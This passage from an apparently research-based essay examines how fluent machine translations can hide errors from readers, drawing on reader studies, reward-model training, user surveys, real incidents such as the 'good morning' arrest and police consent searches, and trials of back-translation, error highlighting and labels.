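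After reading the long extracts, participants preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance. In the side-by-side comparisons, they chose it in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant preference. They also rated the human versions significantly higher for smoothness. One reader called a machine version "translation for dummies". But many found the machine translations readable, and in 54% of the ratings, readers said they would be fairly or very willing to continue with them.

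These readers generally thought the human translations were better written than the language models' translations. They compared only the English texts, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted a less accurate translation because it was smoother. Their expectations may have influenced their choices. The readers tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, although they correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases.

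Automatic measures, including language models used as judges, gave the machine translations higher scores than the human ones. Large studies often have to rely on such measures. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026), for example, compares fluency and faithfulness in more than 130,000 paragraphs and uses a model called COMET-KIWI to estimate faithfulness. Developers often train such models on human ratings. If fluency influenced those ratings, it could also influence the model's estimates. A correlation between fluency and estimated faithfulness would then be as hard to interpret as the 2007 correlation.

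### Training systems on preferences

A bias among raters would do more harm if developers trained systems on their choices. In one common method, people choose the better of two outputs, and developers fit a reward function r to the choices:

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]))

They then adjust the system to produce output with a higher reward. Errors that raters never notice do not lower the reward.

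Suppose raters compare pairs of translations in which one is accurate but stiff and the other is fluent but contains an error of meaning. Raters who notice the error choose the accurate translation, and the rest choose the fluent one. If raters notice the error with probability d, they choose the fluent translation in a proportion 1 − d of comparisons. When d is below one half, the fluent translation receives the higher reward, and training makes such errors more likely.

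If raters without the source caught only 12% of omissions, as in Popović's first study, they would choose the fluent but incomplete translation 88% of the time. Raters who could compare the translation with the source would catch many more omissions. Martindale and Carpuat argue that developers are obliged to pay particular attention to adequacy because people implicitly trust fluent translations.

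Evidence from translation does not show that current methods generally produce fluent but inaccurate translations. For example, training on a language model's judgments improved the overall adequacy of Cohere's North Small Translate. Shayegh and colleagues found that popular automatic measures tend to track adequacy more closely than fluency, so a developer who tunes a system to one of them is more likely to neglect fluency than adequacy. But the ratings for Marcus Aurelius in Mao and colleagues' study hardly rewarded faithfulness, and training on ratings like those would do little to make a system preserve the content.

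The emphasis on adequacy may not last. In the expert annotations from 2023 and 2024, the overall ranking agreed with the adequacy ranking on an average of 96% of system pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76%. One reason is that the systems differed more in adequacy than in fluency. When Shayegh and colleagues constructed artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, the overall ranking agreed with the fluency ranking on 82% of pairs and with the adequacy ranking on 62%. If real systems become equally accurate, rankings produced by the same scoring method will increasingly depend on fluency, even if raters' preferences stay the same.

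Style can also affect how people judge other kinds of text from language models. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked participants how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

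Length is a different cue from fluency, and a translator has less freedom to add text than someone writing an explanation, because the source largely determines the translation's length. Readers may also be able to check the reasons in an explanation against what they know. A translated instruction usually gives no reasons, but a rater who knows both languages can compare it with the original.

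## Surveys, interviews and incidents from everyday use

The people in these experiments and rating campaigns knew that researchers were studying their reactions. Most people use machine translation without being studied. More than a billion people ask Google for a translation each month. They translate about a trillion words, or roughly a thousand each, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). In 2016 Google counted 500 million monthly users of Google Translate, according to *Machine translation in everyone's hands* (Orrego-Carmona, 2022). The two user counts may not be directly comparable, because the newer one seems to include people who translate through Google's search engine and camera tools.

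Many people also translate with chat assistants, though it is harder to tell how many. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, but gives no separate figure for translation. By December the company was reporting 1.2 billion users a week. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that this may count some people more than once, because one person can have several accounts or devices. OpenAI also opened a separate translation page in January without announcing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026).

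Much of this translation is harmless. The phrase people most often translated with Google in April 2026 was "Thank you", and "I love you" was near the top. But at this scale even very rare errors add up. A trillion words a month is about 50 billion 20-word sentences. If one in a million contained a serious error that its reader could not see, there would be 50,000 such errors every month.

### Two surveys in the United Kingdom

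In *Machine translation in society*, Vieira, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,200 UK residents who matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants often used machine translation for things that would rarely have justified paying a professional. In a later presentation of the results, also titled *Machine Translation in Society*, Vieira (2023) reported that only 19 participants (1.6%) said they had used it when they needed urgent help or were in a situation they considered serious, such as in hospital or at a police station. However, the survey took place in mid-2019, before chat assistants were available.

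Serious uses are more common among people who deal with the public at work. For *Uses of AI Translation in Public Services* (2024), Vieira surveyed people who worked in health and social care, legal and emergency services, and the police. According to Slator, 33% of the 2,520 respondents had used machine translation at work, most often to communicate with somebody in the same room. They tended to use their own devices and public websites. Only 15% said their employer recommended machine translation, and 72% said nobody had ever mentioned it in their workplace training. Even so, respondents were generally confident that they could use the tools successfully, and very satisfied with them.

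User satisfaction is hard to interpret because people may not notice a mistranslation. Suppose a social worker types "Do you feel safe at home?" and the app translates it as a question about whether the house is in a safe condition. The client thinks of the new smoke alarm and says yes. The answer makes sense, so the social worker would report that the app worked well. The social worker would see the same exchange if the translation had been correct and the client had honestly answered yes. Vieira's research found no case in which machine translation had directly caused a death or a similar catastrophe. That is somewhat reassuring, but a misunderstanding like this one would probably not have come to light.

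Frequent use does not show that staff were won over by good English. The Linguist reports that many participants disliked the bureaucracy of getting professional help, and that some complained of patchy phone signals and poor sound when they used telephone interpreters. A translation app on a phone has neither problem. Vieira's *On the Frontline of Multilingual Communication* distinguishes tasks that no linguist would have undertaken, where the software fills a gap, from high-risk conversations that ought to involve one. Users could give the same satisfied answer on a questionnaire in either situation.

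### How users check a translation

For *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Robertson, Deng and colleagues ran an online survey in August 2020 asking people how they evaluate translations and what they do about bad ones. They analysed the answers of 119 people who regularly relied on machine translation. Most worked in research or technology, so they probably knew more about the software's weaknesses than the average user.

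Of these, 93% had come across poor translations in at least one setting. They knew that the software struggled with idioms, specialist terms, long passages and languages with little training data. Those who could read the output noticed unnatural grammar, or a tone that was too formal or too casual. They also commonly complained that translations failed to convey the meaning of the source. The 93% can only include people who recognised that a translation was poor.

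Participants liked to check translations with someone who knew the language, but such a person is often unavailable. Some translated the output back into the original language, compared several tools, or looked words up in a dictionary or search engine. These checks take time, and participants did not always do them. One participant had a proficient speaker verify translations at work but not on social media.

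People can use fluency as a rule of thumb for accuracy only if they can read the translation. A tenant who uses machine translation to write to a landlord in a language they do not know cannot tell whether the result is elegant, clumsy or gibberish. If the tenant trusts it, the reason must be something other than how well it reads. Perhaps the software has worked before, or the tenant has no other way to write the letter.

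Clinicians often can't tell whether a translation is correct. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States, including surgeons, nurses and midwives, for *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022). They generally turned to professional interpreters first. One surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish, to confirm a word, because it was possible to see whether the Spanish was correct. A family doctor used it "out of sheer desperation" for rarer languages, after waiting on hold for 15 minutes during an early-morning ward round.

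The stakes also mattered to clinicians, who were more willing to use the software to take a medical history than to obtain consent for treatment. A kidney specialist would have called an interpreter for anything that needed consent, because "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate." This worry is partly about blame rather than accuracy. A mistranslated allergy in a medical history could do as much harm as a mistranslated consent form, although the consent error is more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

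Clinicians talking to patients face to face could check for misunderstandings in ways that someone reading a translated leaflet alone cannot. They watched patients' expressions and used "teach-back", in which the patient repeats the plan in their own words. These checks might reveal a misunderstood instruction even if neither side had noticed anything wrong with the translation.

### What people tested when a new translator arrived

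In January 2025, a possible ban on TikTok in the United States led large numbers of its users to join Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform also called RedNote. Within days, the company added translation by a large language model. The Chinese title of its announcement meant "Xiaohongshu's translation function is here". The English beside it, "Translation is coming", was fluent but could lead a reader to think that the feature was not ready yet.

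In *Machine Translation in the Wild*, Sui He (2026) analysed 6,723 comments under 11 official posts about the feature. Two language models sorted the comments, and the analysis used the 4,519 on which they agreed. Of these, 3,045 expressed an opinion, and 78% of those were positive. Commenters were grateful to have a translator at all, praised the programmers, and were pleased that it could handle abbreviations and slang. Opinions of the tool for private messages were less favourable, with 38% negative, but there were only 144 of them.

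Users wrote another 679 comments to test the translator. They tried single words, abbreviations, internet slang and text in symbols or code, and reacted with delight when it deciphered them. Few tried the more conventional sentences that people would need it for. Sui He warns that this could lead users to accept its translations uncritically.

These were real tests of accuracy in one respect, since a person who types a familiar abbreviation knows what it stands for and can tell whether the answer is right. But getting an abbreviation right is weak evidence that a system will translate other kinds of text accurately. A system might recognise an obscure abbreviation because it appears thousands of times in the training data, and still drop a "not" from an ordinary sentence about tablets. Users may therefore overestimate a translator because they saw it do something that looked difficult, which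 has little to do with fluency.

The comments cannot show whether this happened. They were posted in the first ten days by people who chose to respond to the company's own promotion. For each post, the data included the 300 comments the platform ranked highest, plus replies, so popular reactions were more likely to be included. A user who privately tested the translator on a rental contract and then stopped using it would not appear in the data.

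### The "good morning" arrest

The best-known case of harm from a mistranslation happened in October 2017, when a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an article on a professional interpreter's blog, attackers had used bulldozers before, and Israeli police took the picture and its translated caption as a possible threat. They arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to reports from the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. The police released him when they discovered the mistake, and Facebook apologised.

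Fluency probably did little to persuade the police. A two-word phrase leaves little room for clumsy wording, so the lack of it was poor evidence of whether the translation was accurate. The bulldozer in the photograph did much more to make the translation believable. Under a photograph of a birthday cake, "attack them" would have looked like a mistake or a joke. Prior suspicion and perhaps haste are more convincing explanations than a shortage of interpreters, because Arabic speakers are easy to find in Israel.

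The error could mislead the officers only because it was readable. If the software had produced gibberish or left the caption in Arabic, they would have needed an Arabic reader, who would have seen that it said "good morning".

The police should have asked an Arabic speaker even if the software was very accurate. Suppose that one post in a million is a real threat, and that the software translates all of these correctly but mistranslates one harmless post in 100,000 as a threat. Among 100 million posts there will be 100 real threats and about 1,000 false ones, so a post that reads as a threat in translation has only a 9% chance of being one. If a picture of a bulldozer is ten times as common with real threats as with false ones, the chance rises to 50%. The police would still be wrong half the time, and an Arabic speaker could catch these errors by glancing at the original posts.

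### Permission to search a car

In September 2017 a Kansas trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, a driver who knew little English. The trooper used Google Translate to ask "Can I search the car?", and it gave *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* The Spanish is grammatical, but *buscar* means "to look for", so the question asks for permission to find the car. Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court later excluded the drugs as evidence because the driver had not given clear, voluntary consent.

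It is unclear whether fluency misled anyone here. The trooper relied on the Spanish but, like the tenant, could not judge how well it read. Cruz-Zamora could, and he might have found the question strange because it was asked beside the car. People may also say yes to a police officer without being sure what they are agreeing to.

In the second case, the officer had plenty of warning that the translation was unreliable. In December 2018 a Pennsylvania trooper, Jeremy Hoy, stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish, and the two passed a phone with a translation app back and forth. The app left some answers untranslated and translated another as "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". Hoy carried on and obtained what seemed to be consent to a search, although the police vehicle contained professionally translated Spanish consent forms. A court excluded the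 evidence from this search too, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2021.

The trooper kept using the app after seeing that it was failing, even though a better option was available, so fluent English can't explain the decision. Convenience and the wish to get on with the search seem the most likely reasons. The trooper ignored warning signs that a more fluent app would have removed.

### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

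In February 2025 an automatic subtitle service at the Japanese public broadcaster NHK, which relied on Google Translate, mistranslated the name of the Senkaku Islands. Japan controls the islands, and China also claims them. rpstranslations reports that NHK discontinued the service. The broadcaster's mistake was to trust the system as a whole. If subtitles go out automatically, nobody at the station reads each one, so the fluency of the mistranslated subtitle may not have fooled anyone there.

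In 2026 Facebook translated a post by BBC Cymru Fyw, the BBC's Welsh-language news service, into English. In the translation, two farmers had completed "an ethnic harvesting challenge" and raised money "to remember two of the victims". *Trust tech translation?* (Holderness, 2026), a piece for a journalists' newsletter, reports a Bluesky user's correction that the farmers had sheared sheep for 24 hours for charity. The web address of the BBC's post supports this, since it includes *her gneifio eithriadol*, Welsh for "exceptional shearing challenge".

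This sentence is grammatical, but "ethnic harvesting" is so strange that most readers would suspect a mistake. The "victims" are more likely to mislead, because people do raise money in memory of victims. If the software had translated the shearing correctly and added only the victims by mistake, an English reader would have had no reason to doubt the sentence, and it might never have become a story. There is no sign that anybody acted on the mistranslation.

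Trained people can let errors through as well. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit, has used AI to help translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles. In spring 2026, Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the association's paid translators after finding invented material in their work, including incorrect references. Colliander (2026) describes the dispute in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* ("AI translates a trillion words a month"), an article for the Swedish news site Realtid. Fluent output may have contributed, because a reference that looks right gives a translator little reason to open the cited source. But checking references is also slow, and a translator in a hurry might skip it however the text reads.

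### Medical instructions

Some of the clearest examples of fluent errors come from medicine, though the best-known one comes from a test rather than an incident. In 2019 Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate emergency department discharge instructions into Spanish and Chinese. Deng and colleagues report that most of the translations were acceptable, but that a few contained potentially life-threatening mistakes. One English instruction was to "hold the kidney medicine", which in medical English means to stop taking it temporarily, until the patient had spoken to their kidney doctor. In the Chinese translation, the instruction was to keep taking it until then.

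The Chinese instruction wouldn't seem odd to a patient, since doctors often tell people to continue a medicine until their next appointment. Teach-back might have caught the error, because a patient who said "So I keep taking it" would have alarmed the doctor. But the study tested the software, so it shows that such an error can occur but doesn't show that a patient believed it.

Recent AI translations can contain errors that are just as dangerous. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, told the BBC about one in which the symbol μ, for "micro", had become "milli", making the dose a thousand times too high. According to Colliander, who relays the interview, Bereuter thinks such errors are now much harder to spot because the text around them sounds natural.

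The wrong unit would be just as hard to see in bad English, since "5 milligrams" is as grammatical as "5 micrograms". Bereuter's point makes more sense as a claim about attention. Clumsy sentences may prompt a reviewer to check everything, including the doses, much as obvious mistakes made Staub and colleagues' students more alert to subtle ones. Here, though, the translator found the error, and there is no report that any patient took the wrong dose.

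### Errors that nobody reports

In all these stories, somebody discovered the error. A reader who believes a wrong translation and never learns the truth has nothing to report to a survey, a newspaper or a court. Collections of incidents therefore contain too few of the errors that are hardest to notice. This table uses invented figures for 1,000 serious errors, half clumsy and half fluent. It assumes that readers notice 80% of the clumsy errors and 10% of the fluent ones, and report one in ten of those they notice.

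| | Clumsy errors | Fluent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 500 | 500 |
| Errors that readers notice | 400 | 50 |
| Errors that readers report | 40 | 5 |

Someone who collected the 45 reports would conclude that only one in nine serious errors was fluent, when in fact half were. If the software improved so that all its remaining errors were fluent, the reports would almost stop, even if there were just as many fluent errors as before.

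The fluent errors that come to light are also unusual, because people often discover them only when something has gone wrong. The construction worker could explain what the caption meant because the police had arrested him and asked. If they had instead added his name to a list without telling him, he might never have known why officers kept stopping him. Similarly, if the Kansas trooper had found nothing in the car, Cruz-Zamora would probably have driven away, and no court would have asked interpreters to examine the Spanish. Such cases don't show that fluent errors usually lead to arrests or lost evidence, since errors with no visible consequences stay hidden.

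Publicity adds a bias in the other direction. Journalists and bloggers pick the most alarming or comical errors, and some of the people who collect them are translators and interpreters, who compete with the software for work. Correct translations go unreported. A few frightening stories from among a trillion translated words a month are almost no evidence of how often a translation causes harm.

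Checking a set of translations in full, whether or not anyone has complained, avoids much of this problem. The Open Knowledge Association did so for 119 Wikipedia articles in ten language pairs, which took 1,068 hours of translation work. People changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. Three-quarters of their corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning of the original. John Zimmerman, the association's founder, concluded that the texts could not be published without review. In the dispute with Wikipedia's editors, he wrote that the editors had flagged far fewer than 1% of the association's articles. But that figure counts only articles in which somebody noticed a problem, so it leaves out any that nobody has compared with the source.

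Even a full check for errors doesn't show how many people believe them. A hospital could estimate this by phoning a random sample of patients a few days after they went home with machine-translated instructions. An interpreter would ask each patient which medicines they were taking and how, and compare the answers with what the doctor had written. Calls to patients who had received the same kind of instructions from a professional translator would show how many mistakes people make without machine translation. The interpreter could also ask whether anything in the instructions had seemed doubtful, and whether the patient had anyone to ask.

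## Trials of tools and training that help readers notice errors

Follow-up calls would find misunderstandings only after patients had gone home. Researchers have also tried to prevent them by giving people more information about a translation or teaching them how translation software fails. These trials help to explain why people are misled, because an aid that improves decisions probably supplies information people lacked, while one that only makes them more confident leaves out something they needed.

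A useful aid makes people reject more bad translations and still accept good ones. Measuring only the first would be misleading, because someone who rejects everything never passes on an error. One way to combine the two is

D = P(accept | good) − P(accept | bad)

D is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses. Someone who accepts 90% of good translations and 60% of bad ones has a D of 0.3. If a warning lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, that person becomes more cautious, but D stays at 0.3.

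### Deciding whether to share a translation

Ki and colleagues asked 73 English speakers in the United States, who knew little or no Spanish, to imagine passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to check it first. They then reconsidered with one of four aids. The researchers excluded one participant who failed the attention checks, which left 18 people in the group for each aid.

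Error highlights coloured the Spanish words that a quality model flagged as errors. For the written explanation, the language model Llama 3 assessed the translation in a sentence or two. The back-translation used Google Translate to turn the Spanish back into English. The last aid was a table of questions that Llama 3 wrote about the English sentence and answered twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Matching answers appeared in orange and different ones in blue. If a translation had dropped a warning about milk, the question might be "Can I take the tablets with milk?", with the answer "no" from the original and "yes" from the back-translation.

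Five bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe to share and ten unsafe. The table shows participants' decisions before and after they saw the aid. The figures for good and bad translations come from the study's counts of individual decisions.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Good translations accepted | Bad translations rejected | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% → 65% | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% | 0.20 → 0.29 |
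| Written explanation | 63% → 69% | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% | 0.26 → 0.37 |
| Back-translation | 60% → 72% | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% | 0.20 → 0.43 |
| Questions and answers | 66% → 77% | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% | 0.32 → 0.54 |

All the aids except error highlights significantly improved overall accuracy. People with the question table had the best final results, but they had also started with the best results. Back-translation improved D by about the same amount.

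Written explanations helped people reject bad translations but not accept good ones. The drop in good translations accepted, from 73% to 69%, is only seven decisions out of 180, so it may be due to chance. But a drop of that size would matter in ordinary use, where most translations are good. If 50 translations in 1,000 were bad and people behaved as they did in this trial, explanations would stop about eight more bad translations, but people would also withhold nearly 40 more good ones. The question table would stop about as many bad ones, and people would withhold about 65 fewer good ones.

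An explanation gives the language model's verdict on the translation, which readers who know no Spanish can't check. One participant wrote of the explanations, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." People changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases with explanations, 10.0% with highlights, 7.8% with the question table and 7.2% with back-translation. They still rated explanations as helpful as the question table (both 4.39 out of 5).

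Ki and colleagues call these changes for the worse "over-reliance", meaning reliance on the aid rather than on the translation. They call sticking with a wrong decision "under-reliance", which happened in 25.6% of cases with highlights, 21.1% with back-translation, 18.1% with explanations and 15.3% with the question table. The second term doesn't always fit. If a back-translation looked just like the original, a person who kept approving a bad translation was relying on the aid completely.

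No group reconsidered its decisions without an aid, so a second look alone could account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. The people with highlights also had a second look, and they improved much less than those with back-translations.

The participants could read the original but not the translation, so the fluency of the Spanish could not have influenced them. They were like the tenant who writes to a landlord through an app. They made better decisions when they had evidence in a language they could read, which suggests that lack of information was a large part of their problem. The patient who reads a translated leaflet is harder to help. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation would not suit someone who can read only the translation, since that person cannot compare it with the original.

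### How a back-translation can hide an error

The errors in this trial were relatively easy to detect by back-translation. Most of the bad translations were human translations that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by changing or leaving out something important, and nothing would have led Google Translate to undo those changes. When software makes its own mistake, it may reverse that mistake when it translates the text back, hiding it from the reader.

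Suppose a doctor writes "Hold the kidney medicine" (pause it). Here are three German translations, one of them with two possible back-translations.

| German translation | What it tells the patient | Back-translation | What the doctor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Setzen Sie das Nierenmedikament vorübergehend ab.* | Stop taking it for now | Temporarily stop the kidney medicine. | It is right (correct) |
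| *Setzen Sie das Nierenmedikament vorübergehend ab.* | Stop taking it for now | Put the kidney medicine down for a while. | It is wrong (mistaken) |
| *Nehmen Sie das Nierenmedikament weiter ein.* | Keep taking it | Keep taking the kidney medicine. | It is wrong (correct) |
| *Halten Sie das Nierenmedikament.* | Hold it in your hand | Hold the kidney medicine. | It is right (mistaken) |

In the last row, the software translated "hold" word for word as *halten*, then translated *halten* word for word back to "hold". The doctor sees exactly what they wrote and is reassured, although the German is useless. One of the two bad translations therefore has the best-looking back-translation in the table. The question table would miss this error too, because its second set of answers comes from the back-translation.

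### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested back-translation on Google Translate's own errors. They showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, first without help and then with an aid. For 35 physicians, the aid was Google's back-translation. The other 30 saw an automatic quality rating with three levels, from "consistent" with the source to preserving only some of its meaning.

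Three bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and had agreed on how dangerous each would be. The table shows how often the physicians in the trial made the right decision about five of the sentences.

| What the English sentence says | Risk from the translation | Right with back-translation | Right with quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
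| Start taking two antibiotics, at the stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin for pain | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation exposed dangerous errors much better than the quality rating did. Only two of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk received the lowest rating, and two others were rated "consistent". Both high-risk translations received the middle rating, which means that a translation keeps most of the original meaning. The life-threatening one received the lowest rating, and most physicians withheld it. So the physicians seem to have made fairly sensible use of a rating that was often wrong.

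The quality rating nevertheless produced better decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues used a score that adds a physician's stated confidence for each right decision and subtracts it for each wrong one. A physician who was always right and completely confident would score 100. The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the rating, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, an increase that could easily be chance. The rating group did better than the back-translation group on good translations but worse on bad ones. Perhaps back-translation often turned good Chinese into odd English, so physicians withheld good translations to be safe.

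This does not necessarily make back-translation the worse aid, because the score gives equal weight to withholding a good translation and handing over a bad one. In the trial, physicians were to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. Withholding a good translation would therefore leave the patient without a written reminder, while handing over a bad one could lead to the wrong dose of an epilepsy drug. A hospital might accept many false alarms to avoid a dosing error.

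### More confidence, but not better translations

In another experiment, back-translation mainly improved people's confidence in the translations, not the quality of the translations. For *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, which they did not know. A screenshot showed what they needed to say, such as a special request to a hotel. They typed it in English, watched the translation appear, and could reword the English until they were satisfied. Depending on the task, they also saw a back-translation, highlights on words that might have caused errors, suggested paraphrases, some combination of these, or no aid. Native speakers later rated the translations.

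Across 2,486 completed tasks, back-translation raised people's confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change the quality of the final translation.

Records of what participants typed help explain this. In just under a third of the tasks, they had written a usable version before the final one. When back-translation was the only aid, rewording improved the match between the translation and the typed English by 0.33 points, but it also moved the typed English 0.24 points away from what the form was supposed to say. The overall gain in accuracy was only 0.10 points and could be due to chance. Participants seem to have simplified their message until the software could handle it, although Zouhar and colleagues point out that the raters may have counted harmless rewording as a change of meaning.

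Rewording the English sometimes fixed the translation, but not always. When one person wrote "I teach my son English", the Czech translation called the son an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" corrected this. Another person replaced "has expired" with "is out of date", and the translation then described an identity card as obsolete.

Some of the extra confidence may have been deserved, because the translations were already good, with an average overall rating of 4.19 out of 5, and there was little left to improve. The published results don't settle this, since they don't show whether back-translation raised confidence more for good translations than for bad ones. In general, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14). Users were about as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one that produced better translations, perhaps because they liked the quick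 response.

Deng and colleagues suggest that additional information can increase trust just by being there, even when it indicates a mistake. That may have happened with the web forms, but it does not always happen. After the medical trial, physicians who had seen back-translations rated their confidence in using Google Translate in the clinic at only 1.6 out of 5. The medical sentences were more error-prone than the hotel requests, so the simplest explanation is that confidence depended partly on what the back-translations contained.

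A back-translation also helps only if people notice how it differs from what they wrote. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, ratings reflected lost content in simple stories but not in Marcus Aurelius, so back-translation may work better for a short instruction than for a contract or an essay.

### Highlighting possible errors

Highlights are supposed to solve this problem by drawing readers' attention to the words likely to be wrong. In the trials by Ki and colleagues and by Zouhar and colleagues, they were the least useful aid. One reason is that readers often could not read the highlighted text. A participant in the Spanish trial complained that the highlights were useless without knowing what the marked words meant. The highlights in the web-form experiment were also unreliable. The model that produced them had been tested on three combinations of language and system, and on the best Czech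 system it scored only 0.14 out of 1 for finding wrong words without marking correct ones.

Highlights are more helpful to people who know both languages. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) marked matching phrases in the source and the translation. Their method removes one pair of phrases at a time and uses a model to measure how similar in meaning the remaining sentences are. If removing a pair makes the sentences much more alike, that pair probably contains the difference in meaning. In the milk instruction, the method might mark "nicht mit Milch" and "with milk".

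Forty people who knew Portuguese and English looked for accuracy errors in English translations, half with highlights and half without. Some errors reversed the meaning by changing one or two words, such as "benefits" to "harms". People found significantly more of these reversals with highlights. The share of their objections that were justified did not change significantly, so there is no sign that they were objecting to everything.

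Without highlights, these bilingual readers often missed the reversals through inattention, even though they had both texts in front of them and had been told to look for errors. They usually noticed invented phrases but sometimes considered them minor.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 24 bilingual people looked for subtler differences between English and French or Spanish sentences. With highlights, they were more accurate and agreed with one another more often, although Briakou and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold (p = 0.1). Users in both experiments liked the highlights but did not fully trust them. Some found differences that the software missed, others reported many false alarms, and others worried that they would pay less attention to unhighlighted text.

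Han and colleagues used the speech translation game to test error highlights on people who, like the patient, were reading the translation. Fifteen players saw the errors highlighted, 15 got a written transcript of the French, and 15 got no help.

| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

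Players with highlights got the most correct answers but the lowest scores. The game deducted points for each replacement, and these players tended to replace every sentence with a highlight in it, including those whose errors did not affect the answer. The highlights did not show which errors mattered, even though the software had found them with the help of a correct English version, which an ordinary app would not have. However, the groups were small, and each included people with very different levels of French.

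### Teaching people about machine translation

Training might help people wherever they read a translation, even when no aid is available. In a 2019 book for researchers who read and publish across languages, Lynne Bowker and Jairo Buitrago Ciro described *machine translation literacy*, which includes knowing what the software does well and badly, deciding when to use it, and writing text that it can translate easily. Sharon O'Brien and Maureen Ehrensberger-Dow took up the idea in 2020, and Xiao and colleagues cite their work for the point that many users don't appreciate the risks of either translation itself or the software. For example, someone who thinks that every word has one equivalent in another language will not expect "hold" to be mistranslated.

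Most of this teaching has taken place at universities. Xiao and colleagues suggest that games like the one in their museum could reach more people, because players experience the consequences of an error without being harmed. Many visitors asked afterwards how the software worked and why it made mistakes, but the researchers did not measure whether they had learned anything. Visitors were slightly less willing to reuse a system that had misled them, but this is not evidence of better judgment, because people can avoid a translator without getting better at telling its good output from its bad.

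The speech translation game provides some direct evidence of learning, although the players with basic French, who most needed help, improved least with practice. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because fluent players did well from the start.

Players learned little from the subject of the passage, although most of the faulty passages were about sport and most of the sound ones were about science. They could have noticed this without knowing any French. People may need to be told which subjects a system handles badly, since the players did not work it out in a session of up to 40 minutes. Han and colleagues did not test anyone later, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasted.

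Translation students can learn to look beyond style, at least when an assignment requires it. *Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation* (2026) describes 22 student reports on errors in AI translations. Nineteen discussed terminology, 15 accuracy, and 14 fluency or style. The study has no reports from before the course or from students who did not take it, so it can't show that the teaching led students to look beyond style.

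No published trial appears to have randomly assigned ordinary readers to learn about machine translation, then compared how well trained and untrained readers judged fluent errors. Research on repeated statements gives some reason to expect that specific feedback would work better than a general warning. But feedback on past errors can only teach readers that fluent translations are sometimes wrong, not whether a particular translation is accurate.

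### Labels

A label saying "translated by a machine" is much cheaper than a course. Websites and social networks often translate text automatically, and readers may not realise it without a label, though a label adds nothing for someone who has just typed a sentence into a translation app. Good machine output is hard to recognise. After reading a single version of an extract, readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study correctly judged whether a person or a machine had translated it in only 34 of 60 cases.

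No one seems to have published a trial of such labels on translations. Most experiments with labels on text that AI wrote, or appeared to have written, suggest that a label makes people more doubtful but no better at judging the text. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* reports on two experiments at the University of Zurich with nearly 2,000 participants. An "AI-generated" label made headlines less credible whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

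Labels can harm judgment. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made correct scientific information seem less credible. The label affected true and false information differently, which they call a "truth-falsity crossover effect". If a label on translations made people doubt mainly the accurate ones, D would fall.

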